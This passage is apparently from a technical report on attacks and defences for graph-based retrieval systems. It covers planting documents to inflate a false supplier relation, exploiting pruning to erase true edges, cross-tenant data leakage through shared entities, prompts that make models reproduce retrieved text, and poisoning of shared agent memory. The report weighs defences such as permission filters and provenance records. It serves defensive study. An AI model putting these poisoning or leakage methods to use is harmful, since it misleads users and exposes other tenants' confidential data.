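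Liang and colleagues found that increasing the number of supporting relations from none to three raised the attack success rate by 40 to 60%, although they don't make clear whether these are percentage points. Increasing the number from the default of five to ten added only 1%. In this test the attacker knew the part of the graph behind each question, so wrong guesses could not weaken the attack.

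The levelling off is expected in a ranking, because once Orrin has more edges than Harlow, its relation already comes first and further edges can't improve its position. The number of edges Orrin needs probably depends on the graph, though. Five more could make a large difference if Harlow had only a few, but would matter much less in a company archive where Harlow had 100.

The test also changed more than degree. The supporting text gives the search more entities to select and, in Liang and colleagues' example, restates the false relation. A cleaner test would have given the planted entity the same number of edges to unrelated names. Without that comparison, the result shows that supporting text helps a great deal, but not how much of the help comes from degree.

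### Giving hubs less influence

Operators could rank a node by the number of distinct documents that mention it instead of by its edges. Ten chunks from one brochure would then count once. But an attacker could split the brochure into ten documents, and it is difficult to tell whether documents are independent. The rule also gives too little weight to facts with a single good source. A new supplier may appear only in its contract, while a rumour about the old one appears in 20 newsletters.

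Another option is to limit the number of edges that a chunk can create. A limit of 20 would cut the co-mention edges from 1,900 to 200, but it might not reduce Orrin's degree, because all 19 of Orrin's edges from each chunk could be among the 20 kept. The limit has to apply to each entity. If an entity can gain at most three edges from a chunk, Orrin gains no more than 30 from the ten chunks. But if a genuine document lists 40 suppliers of one carmaker in a single chunk, the graph loses 37 of the carmaker's links to them.

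Dividing each chunk's influence among its edges avoids that loss. In a chunk with 20 names, each of Orrin's 19 edges would have a weight of 1/19, so the chunk would add a total weight of one. Ten such chunks would add ten, the same as in a mention graph. This helps only if the search uses weights. A random walk can use them, but Microsoft's local search and LightRAG both give priority to the number of edges. Microsoft's *Default Configuration Mode (using YAML/JSON)* describes a setting, on by default, that normalises the weights of co-mention edges, but it wouldn't change a ranking based on the number of edges.

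Other systems reduce the influence of common entities. In HippoRAG, Gutiérrez and colleagues multiply the starting probability of each entity in the question by its node specificity, which is one divided by the number of passages that mention the entity. If a question names both Stanford and Alzheimer's, and Stanford appears in fewer passages, the walk starts from Stanford more often.

Gutiérrez and colleagues measured the effect of this adjustment by removing it. The share of needed passages found in the top two results (recall) fell from 57.4% to 54.7% on average across three sets of questions. It fell by about three points on MuSiQue and four on HotpotQA, but by less than one on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the entities probably differ less in how common they are. The adjustment therefore improves ordinary retrieval a little, but it was not designed as a defence, and these tests involved no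 attacker.

Node specificity applies only to the entities where the walk starts, so it doesn't weaken a hub that the walk reaches later. It also depends on how many passages mention an entity, whereas co-mention degree depends on how many names each passage contains. If Orrin appeared in ten passages before the attack, the ten new chunks would halve its starting weight but could multiply its degree by 20.

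An attacker could also use the adjustment to weaken a genuine entity. Suppose a question names Harlow and Denby, and each appears in ten passages, so the walk starts from each equally often. If someone adds 90 harmless-looking passages that mention Harlow, its starting weight falls to a tenth, and the walk starts there only about 9% of the time. *Optimizing Hypergraph-Based RAG* (2026) also divides an entity's starting score by the number of chunks it is connected to, so the same attack might work there.

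Lau and colleagues tried a more selective method called CatRAG. For each question, a language model rates at most 15 edges around each of up to five starting entities. CatRAG sets the weight of irrelevant edges to zero and multiplies by five the weight of edges that lead directly to an answer. It also adds the names in the question as weak starting points and favours passages that support the facts it has matched to the question.

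The share of probability at the best-connected 1% of nodes fell only from 45.7% to 42.5%, but retrieval improved more than that might suggest. On HoVer, a set of claims that require three or four linked facts, the system found all the necessary documents for 42.5% of the claims, compared with 34.8% for HippoRAG 2. The other changes contributed to this gain, and removing the extra starting points hurt recall on HoVer more than removing the edge ratings did. The ratings can also require the model to assess up to 75 edges per question, which makes each search slower and more expensive.

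CatRAG should handle irrelevant hubs better than well-aimed false edges. A model asked who supplies Denby would probably rate an edge to an exhibition hall low and "Orrin Metals, supplies, Denby Motors" high, because the second edge directly answers the question. Lau and colleagues didn't test CatRAG on poisoned graphs.

### Removing hubs altogether

The simplest response is to delete nodes with too many edges. Microsoft offers settings that remove "overly-connected or rare nodes", mainly to get cleaner communities. The maximum degree is expressed in standard deviations, so it adapts to the graph, but the defaults that Mintlify lists include no maximum. They require only that nodes appear at least twice and that edges reach the 40th percentile by weight. Another setting, on by default, removes "ego nodes". Microsoft doesn't define the term, but it usually means the node at the centre of a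 neighbourhood, so this setting may remove some hubs.

If an operator uses these defaults, the minimum of two appearances would defeat the simplest version of the attack. The 190 new firms appear only once each, so pruning would remove them along with Orrin's edges to them. An attacker could get around this by naming every firm twice. Pruning would also remove a real foundry that appears in only one memo.

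Setting a maximum degree, which limits how many neighbours a node can have, does more harm because many hubs are genuine. Denby Motors would be the largest hub in its own purchasing archive, and the edges at that node are needed to work out which firms a fire at Orrin would affect. Deleting a node with 200 neighbours removes 200 edges and up to 19,900 two-step paths between those neighbours.

Retrieval can depend heavily on such paths. When Gutiérrez and colleagues scored only the entities in the question and left out the walk, average recall in the top five results fell from 72.9% to 56.2%. They didn't measure how much of that loss came from hubs, but a rule that deletes the best-connected nodes could remove many useful links.

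A maximum also lets attackers remove a node they can't edit. Someone who wanted to hide Denby's real supplier, Harlow Castings, could list it beside enough new names to push it over the limit, and the operator's pruning would then delete it. Lowering a hub's rank is safer because the true edge stays in the graph, where a search can still find it.

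## How do shared names connect documents that access rules keep apart?

A hub can also join documents that belong to different tenants. Suppose a software company runs one retrieval system for two rival carmakers, Denby Motors and Kestrel Cars. Each may read only its own documents, but both buy from Orrin Metals, and the graph has a single node for Orrin.

A buyer at Denby asks whether Orrin delivers on time. The system starts with an ordinary passage search, which skips Kestrel's documents, and finds a Denby memo that names Orrin. It then follows a mention edge from the memo to the Orrin node, and another to a Kestrel chunk containing Kestrel's negotiated prices. Unless the system checks permissions again after following these edges, the answering model receives Kestrel's prices along with Denby's memo.

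### Entities without owners

A chunk can take its access rules from its source file, but the Orrin node has no single source file because the pipeline built it from mentions in both companies' documents. Neither company owns the name. Assigning the node to Denby would stop Kestrel from searching for its own supplier. The simplest choice is to leave the owner blank, as Thornton did for every entity in a graph of synthetic company documents.

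The number of routes a shared node creates across the boundary is the number of chunks that name it on one side multiplied by the number on the other. If Denby names Orrin in 12 chunks and Kestrel names it in 30, the node joins 12 × 30 = 360 cross-tenant pairs. If Denby adds ten more such chunks, the total rises to 22 × 30 = 660.

The 300 new pairs give Denby's searches ten more starting points, so more of Denby's questions lead to Orrin. They don't let Denby reach more of Kestrel's text, because Kestrel still has only 30 chunks that name Orrin. And if the search picks only ten of Orrin's other chunks at random, the new chunks displace some of Kestrel's.

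| | Before | After Denby adds ten chunks |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-tenant pairs | 360 | 660 |
| Kestrel chunks among the ten, starting from a Denby chunk | 7.3 | 5.9 |
| Denby chunks among the ten, starting from a Kestrel chunk | 2.9 | 4.3 |

As the last row shows, text written at Denby now reaches Kestrel's answering model more often. Someone at Denby could therefore poison the graph by planting a false claim about Orrin in Denby's own files, and that claim could appear in Kestrel's answers.

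An added chunk makes the most difference where no route existed before. If 30 Kestrel chunks name a confidential project and no Denby chunk does, adding one Denby chunk that names it creates the project's first 30 cross-tenant pairs, but its writer has to know or guess the project's name.

### How often did questions retrieve forbidden text?

The main evidence comes from Thornton's 2026 study, a single-author preprint now in its third version. It covers three collections:

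- 1,000 synthetic documents about engineering, finance, personnel and security, divided among four tenants, with 40 names that appear across tenants
- 50,000 emails from the collapsed energy company Enron, with five departments as the tenants
- annual reports that 20 companies filed with the US financial regulator, with four industry sectors as the tenants

Each document also had one of four sensitivity levels, from public to restricted. For each question, the system took ten chunks from a passage search that applied the user's permissions, then added as many as 100 nodes from the graph.

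The main measure, which Thornton calls retrieval pivot risk, is the share of questions for which the system retrieved at least one unauthorised item. An item counted as unauthorised if it belonged to another tenant or required a higher clearance than the user had, but entity nodes didn't count.

| Collection | Known shared entities | Questions that retrieved unauthorised items (%) | Unauthorised items per question | All items per question |
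|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents, ordinary questions | 40 | 95.4 | 16.0 | 110 |
| Enron emails | 19 | 69.5 | 7.1 | 45 |
| Company filings | 13 | 8.5 | 0.4 | 39 |

Passage search alone retrieved nothing unauthorised in any of the three collections. Its permission filter explains this, since *Securing the Agent* (2026) reports that retrieval without such a check leaked other tenants' data in 98 to 100% of probes. The graph search that followed bypassed the filter.

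Thornton also reports an amplification factor, the leakage with the graph divided by the leakage without it. Leakage without the graph is zero, so the study divides by 0.1 instead and gets a factor of 160 for ordinary questions on the synthetic documents. Dividing by 0.5 would give 32. The difference of 16 items per question, which Thornton treats as the primary measure, is easier to interpret.

Another measure, pivot depth, is the number of steps from the starting point to the first unauthorised item. It was two in every leaking case, because the shortest route between two chunks that share a name goes from the first chunk to the shared entity and then to the second chunk.

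The 69.5% leak rate for Enron covers 200 questions, half of which were designed to exploit shared names, although all are labeled benign in the results section. Since 139 questions leaked, at least 39 of the 100 ordinary ones must have, but the true figure could be much higher.

The definition of a leak is also broad, because it includes public documents from another tenant. Thornton's keyword rules labelled 92% of the Enron emails public, so many of the Enron leaks may have been routine messages from another department. The company filings are all public, but the study treated some as secret.

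In the synthetic test, the user always belonged to the engineering tenant, but the questions also covered finance, personnel and security. An engineer who asks about a vendor's contract probably gets closer to finance documents than one who asks how a server works. The 350 questions also came from a small set of templates, so they are less varied than one would expect from that many questions.

### Routes through dates and sums of money

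An operator might try to solve the problem by finding the names that tenants share and treating them differently. Thornton tested how much those names matter by rebuilding the synthetic collection with between zero and 40 deliberately shared entities, then running 100 questions meant to exploit such names against each version.

Even with none, 93% of the questions retrieved something unauthorised. With all 40, the rate was 94%. The shared names did increase the amount of leaked material, from an average of 21.5 items per question to 34.5. (In the main test, which also had 40 shared names, questions of this kind leaked only 19.4 items on average. The paper doesn't explain the difference.)

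The extractor also created many links through dates, sums of money and generic terms, which it had turned into entities. In the main test, 52% of the ordinary questions that leaked did so through these links, with none of the known shared names at the first step. If two tenants each have 200 chunks that mention March, a node for "March" links 40,000 pairs of chunks across the two tenants. Among the known shared names, employees' names caused the most leaks and appeared in 31% of the leaking ordinary questions.

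A stricter extractor should close some of these routes. In *post-graph-rag*, Rajah (2026) describes an open-source engine that doesn't store bare quantities as entities. This rule was meant to improve the graph, and the paper doesn't measure its effect on leakage.

Better passage search made the leakage slightly worse. When Thornton switched to a stronger embedding model, the rate for ordinary questions rose from 95.4% to 99.4%. Thornton attributes this to more relevant chunks mentioning more entities, which give the graph search more paths to follow.

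It is less clear why the company filings leaked so little. Thornton attributes this to fewer distinctive connections across sectors, and concludes that leakage depends on how densely shared entities connect the tenants. But the filings graph has about 22 edges per node, compared with about six in each of the other two. In the synthetic test, the number of deliberately shared names also barely affected the leakage rate. The way the search fills its quota of nodes may matter as much. The three collections differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to settle the question.

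Nobody appears to have replicated the study. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists the study's permission check among the available defences but does not test it. Rajah independently describes the same mechanism, in which a search confined to one group's documents finds a permitted entity and the next step follows an edge into another group's data. Rajah's account supports the explanation but gives no leakage rate to compare with Thornton's.

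### Did planted documents increase the leakage?

Thornton also tested four attacks in which someone with an ordinary account in one tenant adds nine to 20 chunks to try to retrieve other tenants' data. Seed steering adds text that resembles likely questions, so that passage search finds it, and that names entities close to sensitive material. Entity anchoring repeats the name of one such entity. Neighbourhood flooding adds many new links around an entity, and the bridge attack names entities from both tenants in the same chunk.

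Under each attack, every question retrieved unauthorised items, 20.5 on average, but the system leaked almost as much without any planted text. On the 150 questions designed to exploit shared names, it already retrieved unauthorised items 94.7% of the time, with 19.4 per question.

Each attack was tested on only ten questions. If each question independently had a 94.7% chance of leaking without an attack, all ten would leak 58% of the time. The paper doesn't report the obvious control, which is to run the same ten questions on the unmodified graph.

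All four attacks also produced the same average of 20.5 items. Thornton attributes this to the limit of 100 graph nodes, which caps the leakage whatever the attacker does, and acknowledges that the planted text added nothing beyond the ordinary overlap. The cap could hide differences between the attacks, but the planted text may also have hardly changed the search. The paper lists between three and six mention edges per attack. If these are totals, flooding the graph with 20 chunks created only four links to the target, far too few for the dense neighbourhood that the attack was supposed to build.

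These attacks were tested on the synthetic documents, where almost every route was already open, so the experiment can't show whether any of them works. They would have more room to make a difference in a collection like the company filings, where more than nine in ten questions retrieved nothing unauthorised.

### From retrieved text to answers

Retrieving unauthorised material harms its owner only if the answering model uses it. Thornton gave leaked material to several models from 2024 and 2025 and measured how much of it appeared in their answers. On the synthetic documents, the contamination rate for entity names was 32% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 15% with DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o's rate was 8%, but it refused to answer eight of its ten questions.

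The rates were lower on real documents, at 5 to 13% for Enron and 3 to 4% for the filings. Names are also weak evidence of a leak, because a name that two tenants share may appear in the permitted chunks too. The contamination rate for facts, which is more informative, never exceeded 7.2%.

These figures describe ordinary use, but a user can also ask for the leaked material directly. Liu, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, sent 250 questions, each with an instruction to reproduce what the system had retrieved. On Enron emails, with Qwen-Turbo as the model, Microsoft GraphRAG's answers contained 73.6% of the retrieved entities and 74.0% of the retrieved relations. Under plain passage search, the figures were 10.2% and 6.3%. The instruction was written to draw out entities and relations, which suits a graph, so the comparison doesn't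 establish which kind of system is safer overall. Still, a low contamination rate in ordinary answers offers little protection against an employee who deliberately asks for the material.

### Checking permissions after the search

The most direct defence is to apply the same access rule again once the graph search has finished. According to Thornton, common frameworks such as LangChain, LlamaIndex and Microsoft GraphRAG check permissions only in the first search. The added check keeps a node v for a user u only if

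tenant(v) = tenant(u) and sensitivity(v) ≤ clearance(u).

Thornton calls this per-hop authorisation, but the tested version searches without restriction and then uses the check to filter the results. Leakage fell to zero in all three collections and under every attack.

The count of zero leaks follows largely from the definitions. The study counts an item as a leak if its labels break the access rule, and the filter removes every such item, so the count has to be zero as long as both use the same labels. The experiment does confirm that the code works. The median search took 26.5 milliseconds with the filter and 26.7 without, so any added delay was too small to detect.

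The check also removes much permitted material. Of the 110 items retrieved for an ordinary question on the synthetic documents, 94 were authorised, but only 56 of those passed. The other 38 were entity nodes, whose blank tenant labels can never match the user's. The answering model therefore does not receive the names, types and main relations that these nodes carry. It still receives far more than the ten chunks from passage search, because the check keeps permitted chunks that retrieval reached through an entity.

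Those chunks would disappear if the check ran during the search instead. Thornton suggests that stopping at unauthorised nodes would be equally secure and faster. But with blank labels, every entity is an unauthorised node, so the search would stop at Orrin and never reach Denby's other memos about it. That would remove most of the benefit of a graph.

Filtering afterwards has its own drawback, because forbidden chunks count toward the search limit before the filter discards them. If Kestrel's files named Orrin in 3,000 chunks instead of 30, a Denby search limited to 100 nodes might fill up with Kestrel's text and return almost nothing, although no data would leak.

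The check also depends on accurate labels. Thornton randomly changed the sensitivity labels on up to 5% of nodes and still found no leakage, but did not change the tenant labels. The sensitivity result is surprising, because a restricted engineering document mislabelled as public should sometimes have reached an engineer without clearance. Thornton may have used the altered labels to decide what counted as a leak.

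In another test, the attacker relabelled planted chunks as belonging to the target tenant. This couldn't have helped the attacker read anything, because the filter then hides those chunks from the attacker's own account. But it could endanger the target tenant. If someone at Denby could label a chunk as Kestrel's, the filter would pass it to Kestrel's users as their own document. The study measured only what the attacker's tenant retrieved, so it would have missed this. Thornton does recommend that the system assign the labels, so that uploaders can't choose them.

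A correctly labeled edge can still be false. If an extractor misreads Denby's memo and records Orrin as a current supplier, or a Denby employee plants that claim, the edge still comes from a Denby document, so Denby's users are allowed to see it.

Other people's edges can also affect which permitted items the search selects, and the check does not undo this. In *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) studied memories that several AI agents or people can write to. Adding six edges to HippoRAG 2's graph changed the selected records for up to half of the questions that the system answered through its graph. Every record the reader received was authentic and came from a permitted writer, so a check on the records found nothing wrong.

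They also tried discarding any selected record close to the suspicious edges. This kept the correct record for only 17% of the attacked questions, compared with 50% with no defence, because the attacker's edges led to the victim's own records. Their better solution is to count a writer's edges only where they touch that writer's records. In a conversation memory with two writers, this did not reduce recall, while ignoring everything the other person wrote reduced it by 17.9 percentage points.

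The attacker in these tests could read the shared graph and in most cases wrote edges to it directly. A tenant who can only upload documents would find it harder to control which entities the edges connect, but the permission filter would be no more likely to catch those edges.

### Labelling entities with sets of tenants

Thornton proposes a less wasteful version of the check but has not built or tested it. Each entity would carry the set of tenants whose documents mention it, so Orrin's label would be {Denby, Kestrel}. A search could pass through the node if the user's tenant is in the set. The system would still check every chunk the search reaches, so a Denby user would get Denby's chunks about Orrin and none of Kestrel's. The Orrin node could stay in the results.

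Keeping the node brings back a risk that the simpler filter avoids. Thornton's system passes an entity to the answering model with its name, type and top three relations. If one of these is "Orrin Metals, supplies, Kestrel Cars", a Denby buyer learns the name of a rival's supplier without retrieving any Kestrel chunks. In Microsoft's system, the merged description of Orrin may mix both tenants' secrets in one sentence. The study left entity nodes out of its leakage count, so its figures for the unprotected system may miss leaks of this kind.

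Liu and colleagues found that such descriptions can reveal far more than the source text does. In the Enron test with Qwen-Turbo, Microsoft GraphRAG's answers repeated 3,854 stretches of retrieved material word for word. Only 27 came from the original emails, and the rest came from descriptions the extractor wrote. A check on source chunks alone would not cover those descriptions.

Edges need labels as well. Suppose a confidential Kestrel memo reveals that Orrin is about to buy Harlow Castings. Both firms appear in Denby's documents, so both nodes would have Denby in their sets, and a rule that checks only nodes would let Denby see the planned purchase. The edge has to inherit the permissions of the memo it came from. If documents from both tenants support an edge, the system also has to keep a separate description for each tenant, or show neither the combined one.

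Community reports have the same problem on a larger scale. A report on a cluster around Orrin may draw on hundreds of chunks from both carmakers, and no label on the finished text can separate them. The operator can restrict the report to people allowed to read all of its sources, which probably excludes everyone at both companies, or write a separate report for each tenant.

An attacker can also influence the labels. Anyone at Denby who writes a document naming Kestrel's confidential project adds Denby to that project's set. The chunk check still protects Kestrel's documents, but Denby gains access to the project's node, including its type and relations. When that document is deleted, the system must remove Denby from the set unless another Denby document names the project.

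Set labels are awkward to use in some databases. AWS's *Query a knowledge base connected to an Amazon Neptune Analytics graph* notes that the listContains filter, a natural way to test whether a list includes a given tenant, doesn't work with these graphs. An operator would have to store the tenant list differently, perhaps as a separate yes-or-no field for each tenant.

### Limiting the edges and the distance

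Other defences limit which edges the search can follow instead of checking what it reaches. An edge-type allowlist sets the types allowed for each kind of question. In Thornton's example, searches for general questions can follow mention and dependency edges but not RELATED_TO edges, a catch-all type that the bridge attack is meant to create.

The allowlist leaves the main route open because it permits both mention edges that lead from Denby's memo to Orrin and on to Kestrel's prices. Thornton tested the allowlist only with the permission filter, which had already reduced leakage to zero, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of an allowlist alone. An attacker might also bypass the allowlist by wording a planted relation so that the extractor assigns it an approved type.

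Limiting how many steps a search can take through the graph can prevent leaks completely. When Thornton let the search go only one step from a chunk, nothing leaked, because the search reached entities but no other chunks. However, it also found none of the user's own related documents. The same limit doesn't prevent leaks in a system that starts from entities, as Microsoft's local search does, because one step is enough to reach another tenant's chunk.

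The leakage rate depended heavily on the limit on the total number of nodes. In a test with 100 questions per setting, the rate was about 93% with a limit of 100 nodes, about 66% with a limit of 50, and zero with a limit of 25. Once the total was fixed, the number of branches the search could follow at each node made no difference.

The limit of 25 probably worked because the search collects the nearest nodes first, so the entities named in the starting chunks filled all 25 places before it reached anyone else's documents. If the chunks name only three entities, 22 places remain for nodes beyond them. Thornton's suggested default of 50 would have left about two-thirds of these questions leaking if the permission filter failed. The limit is more useful for reducing clutter. With the permission filter in place, it cut the retrieved material for an ordinary question from 57 items to 29, and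 a further filter on trust scores removed one more.

### Separate graphs, and what products enforce

The cleanest way to prevent cross-tenant paths is to give each tenant its own graph, so that they share no nodes. If Denby and Kestrel have separate graphs, each has its own Orrin node, and there are no cross-tenant pairs however often either company names Orrin. A planted Denby document also can't affect Kestrel's answers. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) describes separate indexes for different permission groups as an established alternative to filtering on labels.

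Rajah's engine can keep tenants' data separate inside one PostgreSQL database. The recommended setup gives each tenant its own set of tables, which also makes it easy to delete a departing customer's data. Within a tenant, the operator can create smaller groups called spaces, each with its own entities, and the system limits both the first search and the later steps to the user's space. One setting lets a query read all of a tenant's spaces, so the operator needs to control who can use it.

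Separate graphs work better for rival companies than for departments. Suppose a Denby manager is allowed to read both finance and engineering documents. With two graphs, the manager can search each one, but the system can't follow a supplier's name from an invoice to a fault report. Documents that everyone may read have to go into every graph, which requires more storage and possibly more extraction. Each graph can still contain documents of different sensitivity, so a junior buyer's question could lead through a shared name to a restricted memo from the same company.

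Database products offer both approaches. Aerospike's *Multi-tenant graphs* describes using role-based permissions to keep tenants' graphs logically isolated. Thornton used Neo4j. A reply in the forum thread *Neo4j multitenancy* recommends either one database per tenant, for total isolation, or fine-grained access control within a shared one, though forum advice is weak evidence of what companies do.

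GitLab, which hosts software projects, plans several checks on each query. GitLab's *Security Architecture* describes a design that separates organisations in storage, limits each query to the parts of the organisation that the user may see, and has the main application check permissions again before it returns the results. GitLab's *GKG Security Workstream* assumes that someone may trick the language model that writes the queries, so the plan doesn't rely on the model to enforce the access rules. The final permission check resembles Thornton's filter, but GitLab's projects are easier to check than a supplier's name found in someone's memo because they already have owners and permissions.

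Other products protect the first search. In a post on Microsoft's community site, gia_mondragon (2025) announced a preview of Azure AI Search that carries a file's permissions from ingestion through to the query. This secures a document index, but if a developer adds a graph search afterwards, that search needs its own permission check.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells a service that works in the order that causes the problem. It searches for relevant chunks, then follows the graph to related ones and retrieves their contents. AWS's *Best practices for metadata filtering in GraphRAG* says that filters can narrow the set of candidate nodes during retrieval, and links them to the vector search. A customer who relies on those filters to separate tenants should check whether they also apply to chunks reached through the graph. One way is to give two test tenants the same supplier, put a made-up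 price in one tenant's files, and ask about the supplier from the other tenant's account.

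## What does recording the source of every edge make possible?

Recording the source of every edge lets an operator trace a false edge to the document it came from, whereas an access label only determines who may read the edge. Suppose Denby's graph contains "Orrin Metals, supplies, Denby Motors", although Denby has never bought anything from Orrin. The extractor may have misread a genuine memo, or someone may have planted the claim. With a good provenance record, the operator can find the document, check its wording and remove anything else extracted from it.

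### A record for one edge

If the false edge came from the purchasing memo about Harlow and Orrin, a usable record might look like this.

| Field | Value for this edge | What the operator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting text | Characters 73 to 159, "In March the company told Harlow…" | Compare the edge with the exact words |
| Document and version | Purchasing memo, version 2 | Find out whether an edit introduced the claim |
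| Stated author | Denby's purchasing manager | Ask the person who supposedly wrote it |
| Uploader | The account that saved version 2 | Find that account's other documents |
| Times | When the account saved the text, and when the extractor ran | Reconstruct the order of events |
| Extractor version | Model, instructions and run number | Find other edges with the same fault |
| Confidence | 0.5 | Decide which edges to review first |
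| Access label | Denby, internal | Hide the edge from other tenants |

The supporting text resolves this case, because the memo says that Denby "would move" its orders. The stated author and the uploader need separate fields because anyone can type a manager's name at the top of a document.

Each record describes one extraction from one text. If the same claim later appears in a trade newsletter, the edge needs a second record alongside the first.

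### Where to keep it

Many graph databases let an operator attach named values, called properties, to an edge. This works well until two documents support the same edge, which then needs separate lists of documents, confidence scores and so on, and the software must keep these lists in the same order. Storing a separate edge for each extraction avoids this, but a search that ranks nodes by degree must then count neighbours instead of edges. Otherwise, ten copies of a claim would raise Orrin's rank.

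RDF, a web standard for storing triples, can't store such details in the triple itself. A named graph gives a group of triples a shared name, so the operator can record their author and date once. RDF-star, an extension of RDF, lets one triple describe another, so each triple can have its own confidence score. However, two documents that yield the same triple would then share one set of details.

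*GraphRAGProv* (El Amrani and Galárraga, 2026) combines the two methods. It gives each source paragraph its own named graph and each extraction its own identifier, even if another passage yields an identical triple. The language model must quote the words behind the subject, the relation and the object, and an ordinary program then searches the text for those quotations. If one is missing, the program prompts the model for a correction, and it never accepts a quotation it hasn't located as exact evidence.

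PROV, a vocabulary the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, gives different systems common terms for such records. It describes things, the activities that produced them, and the people or software responsible. The operator could use PROV to record that an extraction run generated the edge, that the edge derives from the memo, and that the memo is attributed to the purchasing manager. The operator would have to add fields for extraction confidence and access labels.

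Microsoft's system records less about the source of each edge. The chunk identifiers on an edge lead to a document, whose row contains its text, its title (the filename by default) and any free-form metadata the operator supplied when importing a CSV file. That metadata could include the uploader and access label, but the edge table has no field for the exact sentence, the extractor version or a confidence score. An optional claims table provides more detail, giving each claim a short source text, dates and a status of true, false or suspected. It is off by default because, Microsoft says, claim extraction generally needs tuning to be useful.

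Merging descriptions loses more of the record. Suppose the memo says that Denby would move half its orders to Orrin, and a brochure says that Orrin is Denby's main supplier. After Microsoft's pipeline condenses the two descriptions into one, the edge still lists both chunks but doesn't show which chunk supports which claim. The pipeline also adds the edge's weights together, so if the brochure contributed 9 and the memo 4, the table contains only the total of 13.

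An operator can avoid this by keeping every original description with its own record and treating the summary as a copy the system can rebuild. *PAGE-RAG* (2026) avoids long-lived summaries by building a small graph for each question, where each edge stores the source, the sentence and the entity or relation that created the link.

### Tracing a wrong answer

In most graph-based retrieval, a language model writes the answer, so even a complete record of sources can identify only the material the model received. In El Amrani and Galárraga's system, the model instead writes a database query, and the query's result is the answer. The database also computes a formula that shows which extractions it used to produce that result.

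Suppose someone asks which town Denby's brake housings come from. The memo (m) and a newsletter (n) both name Harlow Castings as the supplier, and a trade directory (d) places Harlow in Walsall. The formula for "Walsall" is

m × d + n × d

where multiplication means that the answer needs both facts, and addition separates alternative ways to reach it. The formula also shows what would happen if the operator withdrew a document, although the paper doesn't use it for this. Setting m to zero leaves n × d, so the answer still has support. Setting d to zero leaves nothing.

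The system returned an answer to 327 of 400 test questions and traced 311 of those answers to exact words in the source. It traced answers for 193 of the 200 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA but only 118 of the 200 from MuSiQue. El Amrani and Galárraga built each graph only from passages known to contain the answer. They also gave the model the question and the expected answer while it extracted triples and wrote the query. They acknowledge that the test doesn't establish how well the system would handle new questions.

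A complete trace can still lead to an unsupported edge, and checking only the answer can miss the error. In one case, the system correctly answered that the director of *Meesaya Murukku* comes from India, but the word it cited, "Indian", described the film, not the director. In another, it gave the right year for the closure of a game's publisher without establishing that this company had published the game.

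Missing edges are harder to trace. One question about the birth date of a man's father returned nothing because the graph had two nodes for the father, one with the family relation and the other with the date. Without an answer, the researchers had no trace to follow, so they found the fault by inspecting the graph. The same problem arises when someone removes a true edge by editing a trusted page. The operator can find the loss only by comparing the new extraction with a saved copy of the old one.

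The citations in an answer are an incomplete record of what influenced it. *Why Neighborhoods Matter* (2026) studied systems in which an AI agent explores the graph on its own. Removing the entities that the agent cited often changed the answer, but entities that it visited without citing also had an influence. A planted edge could therefore influence the answer without being cited, so the operator needs a log of everything the search retrieved.

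Microsoft gives each row a short number that generated summaries can cite. The numbering restarts with each run, so after a rebuild, a citation in an earlier answer may lead to a different edge unless the operator has kept the old tables.

### Removing a withdrawn document

If the operator decides that Orrin's brochure is unreliable, the system can remove it from every edge's list of sources and then delete any edge left with no sources. "Orrin Metals, supplies, Denby Motors" disappears if only the brochure supported it, while "Orrin Metals, located in, Sheffield" stays if the trade directory also supports it.

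The surviving edges may also need correcting, because their descriptions may contain the brochure's claims and their weights may include its contribution. The operator then has to rebuild the community reports and embeddings made from those descriptions. With only Microsoft's output tables, the operator would have to extract the remaining chunks again, which could change other edges because extraction varies between runs. Keeping the original extraction output for each chunk avoids this.

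Merged nodes need records too. If the brochure contained a claim that Harlow Castings now trades as Orrin Metals, the pipeline may have merged the two firms' nodes. Deleting the brochure's edges would leave the merged node in place, with Harlow's customers still attached to Orrin. To separate the firms again, the system needs a record of which text caused the merge and which edges each node had before it.

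Deletion also fails if another document has copied the false claim. A newsletter that repeated the brochure's claim would count as a second source, so the false edge would stay in the graph.

### Are three documents three sources?

Suppose three texts state that Orrin supplies Denby, and each has a 0.7 probability of being right. A simple calculation treats them as independent and puts the probability of the claim at 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973. If all three are copies from one uploader, the second and third add no evidence, and the probability stays at 0.7.

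0.973 is the chance that at least one of three independent texts is right. But these texts agree, so they are either all right or all wrong. If the claim can only be true or false, and both were equally likely beforehand, the probability that they are all right is 0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³), or about 0.927. With more possible wrong answers, honest mistakes are less likely to coincide, so agreement is stronger evidence.

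| Calculation | Three independent texts | Three copies |
|---|---|---|
| At least one text is right | 0.973 | 0.7 |
| All agree, with one possible wrong answer | 0.927 | 0.7 |
| All agree, with ten possible wrong answers | 0.999 | 0.7 |

An attacker can easily exploit the rule in the last row by repeating the same wrong answer as often as necessary. Suppose one genuine contract names Harlow as the only supplier, while three documents from one uploader name Orrin. If every document has an accuracy of 0.7, the rule gives Orrin a probability of 0.997 and Harlow 0.002. Counting the uploader's documents as one source gives each firm 0.42, with the rest spread over the other possibilities. The system can then detect that its evidence conflicts, although it still can't identify the real supplier.

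Documents from different uploaders can also share an origin, as when five newsletters quote the same press release. For *GPE*, a test of automated fact-checking, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a graph that links 11,313 pieces of evidence to 4,120 publishers. They tried to merge different names and web addresses for the same publisher into one node. The graph is meant for studying how sources depend on one another, but the fact-checking tests didn't measure whether it helps.

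*Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) links documents instead of publishers. It assumes that documents from the same source group deserve similar trust scores and that documents that contradict each other don't both deserve high ones. If the operator exposes one false brochure, the scores of the uploader's other documents could fall. But the links could also raise the score of a planted document grouped with good ones, and giving copies similar scores doesn't stop three of them from counting as three votes.

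### Separating the source's errors from the extractor's

A source can also look unreliable because the extractor misread it. In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) developed a way to estimate extraction errors separately from errors in the source. They worked at Google with 16 extraction systems, and their earlier research had found that extraction errors were far more common than mistakes on the web pages.

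In their worked example, four web pages give Barack Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan, and two don't mention it. Five extractors of varying quality read the pages and together report "USA" 12 times and "Kenya" 12 times, so a simple vote is tied.

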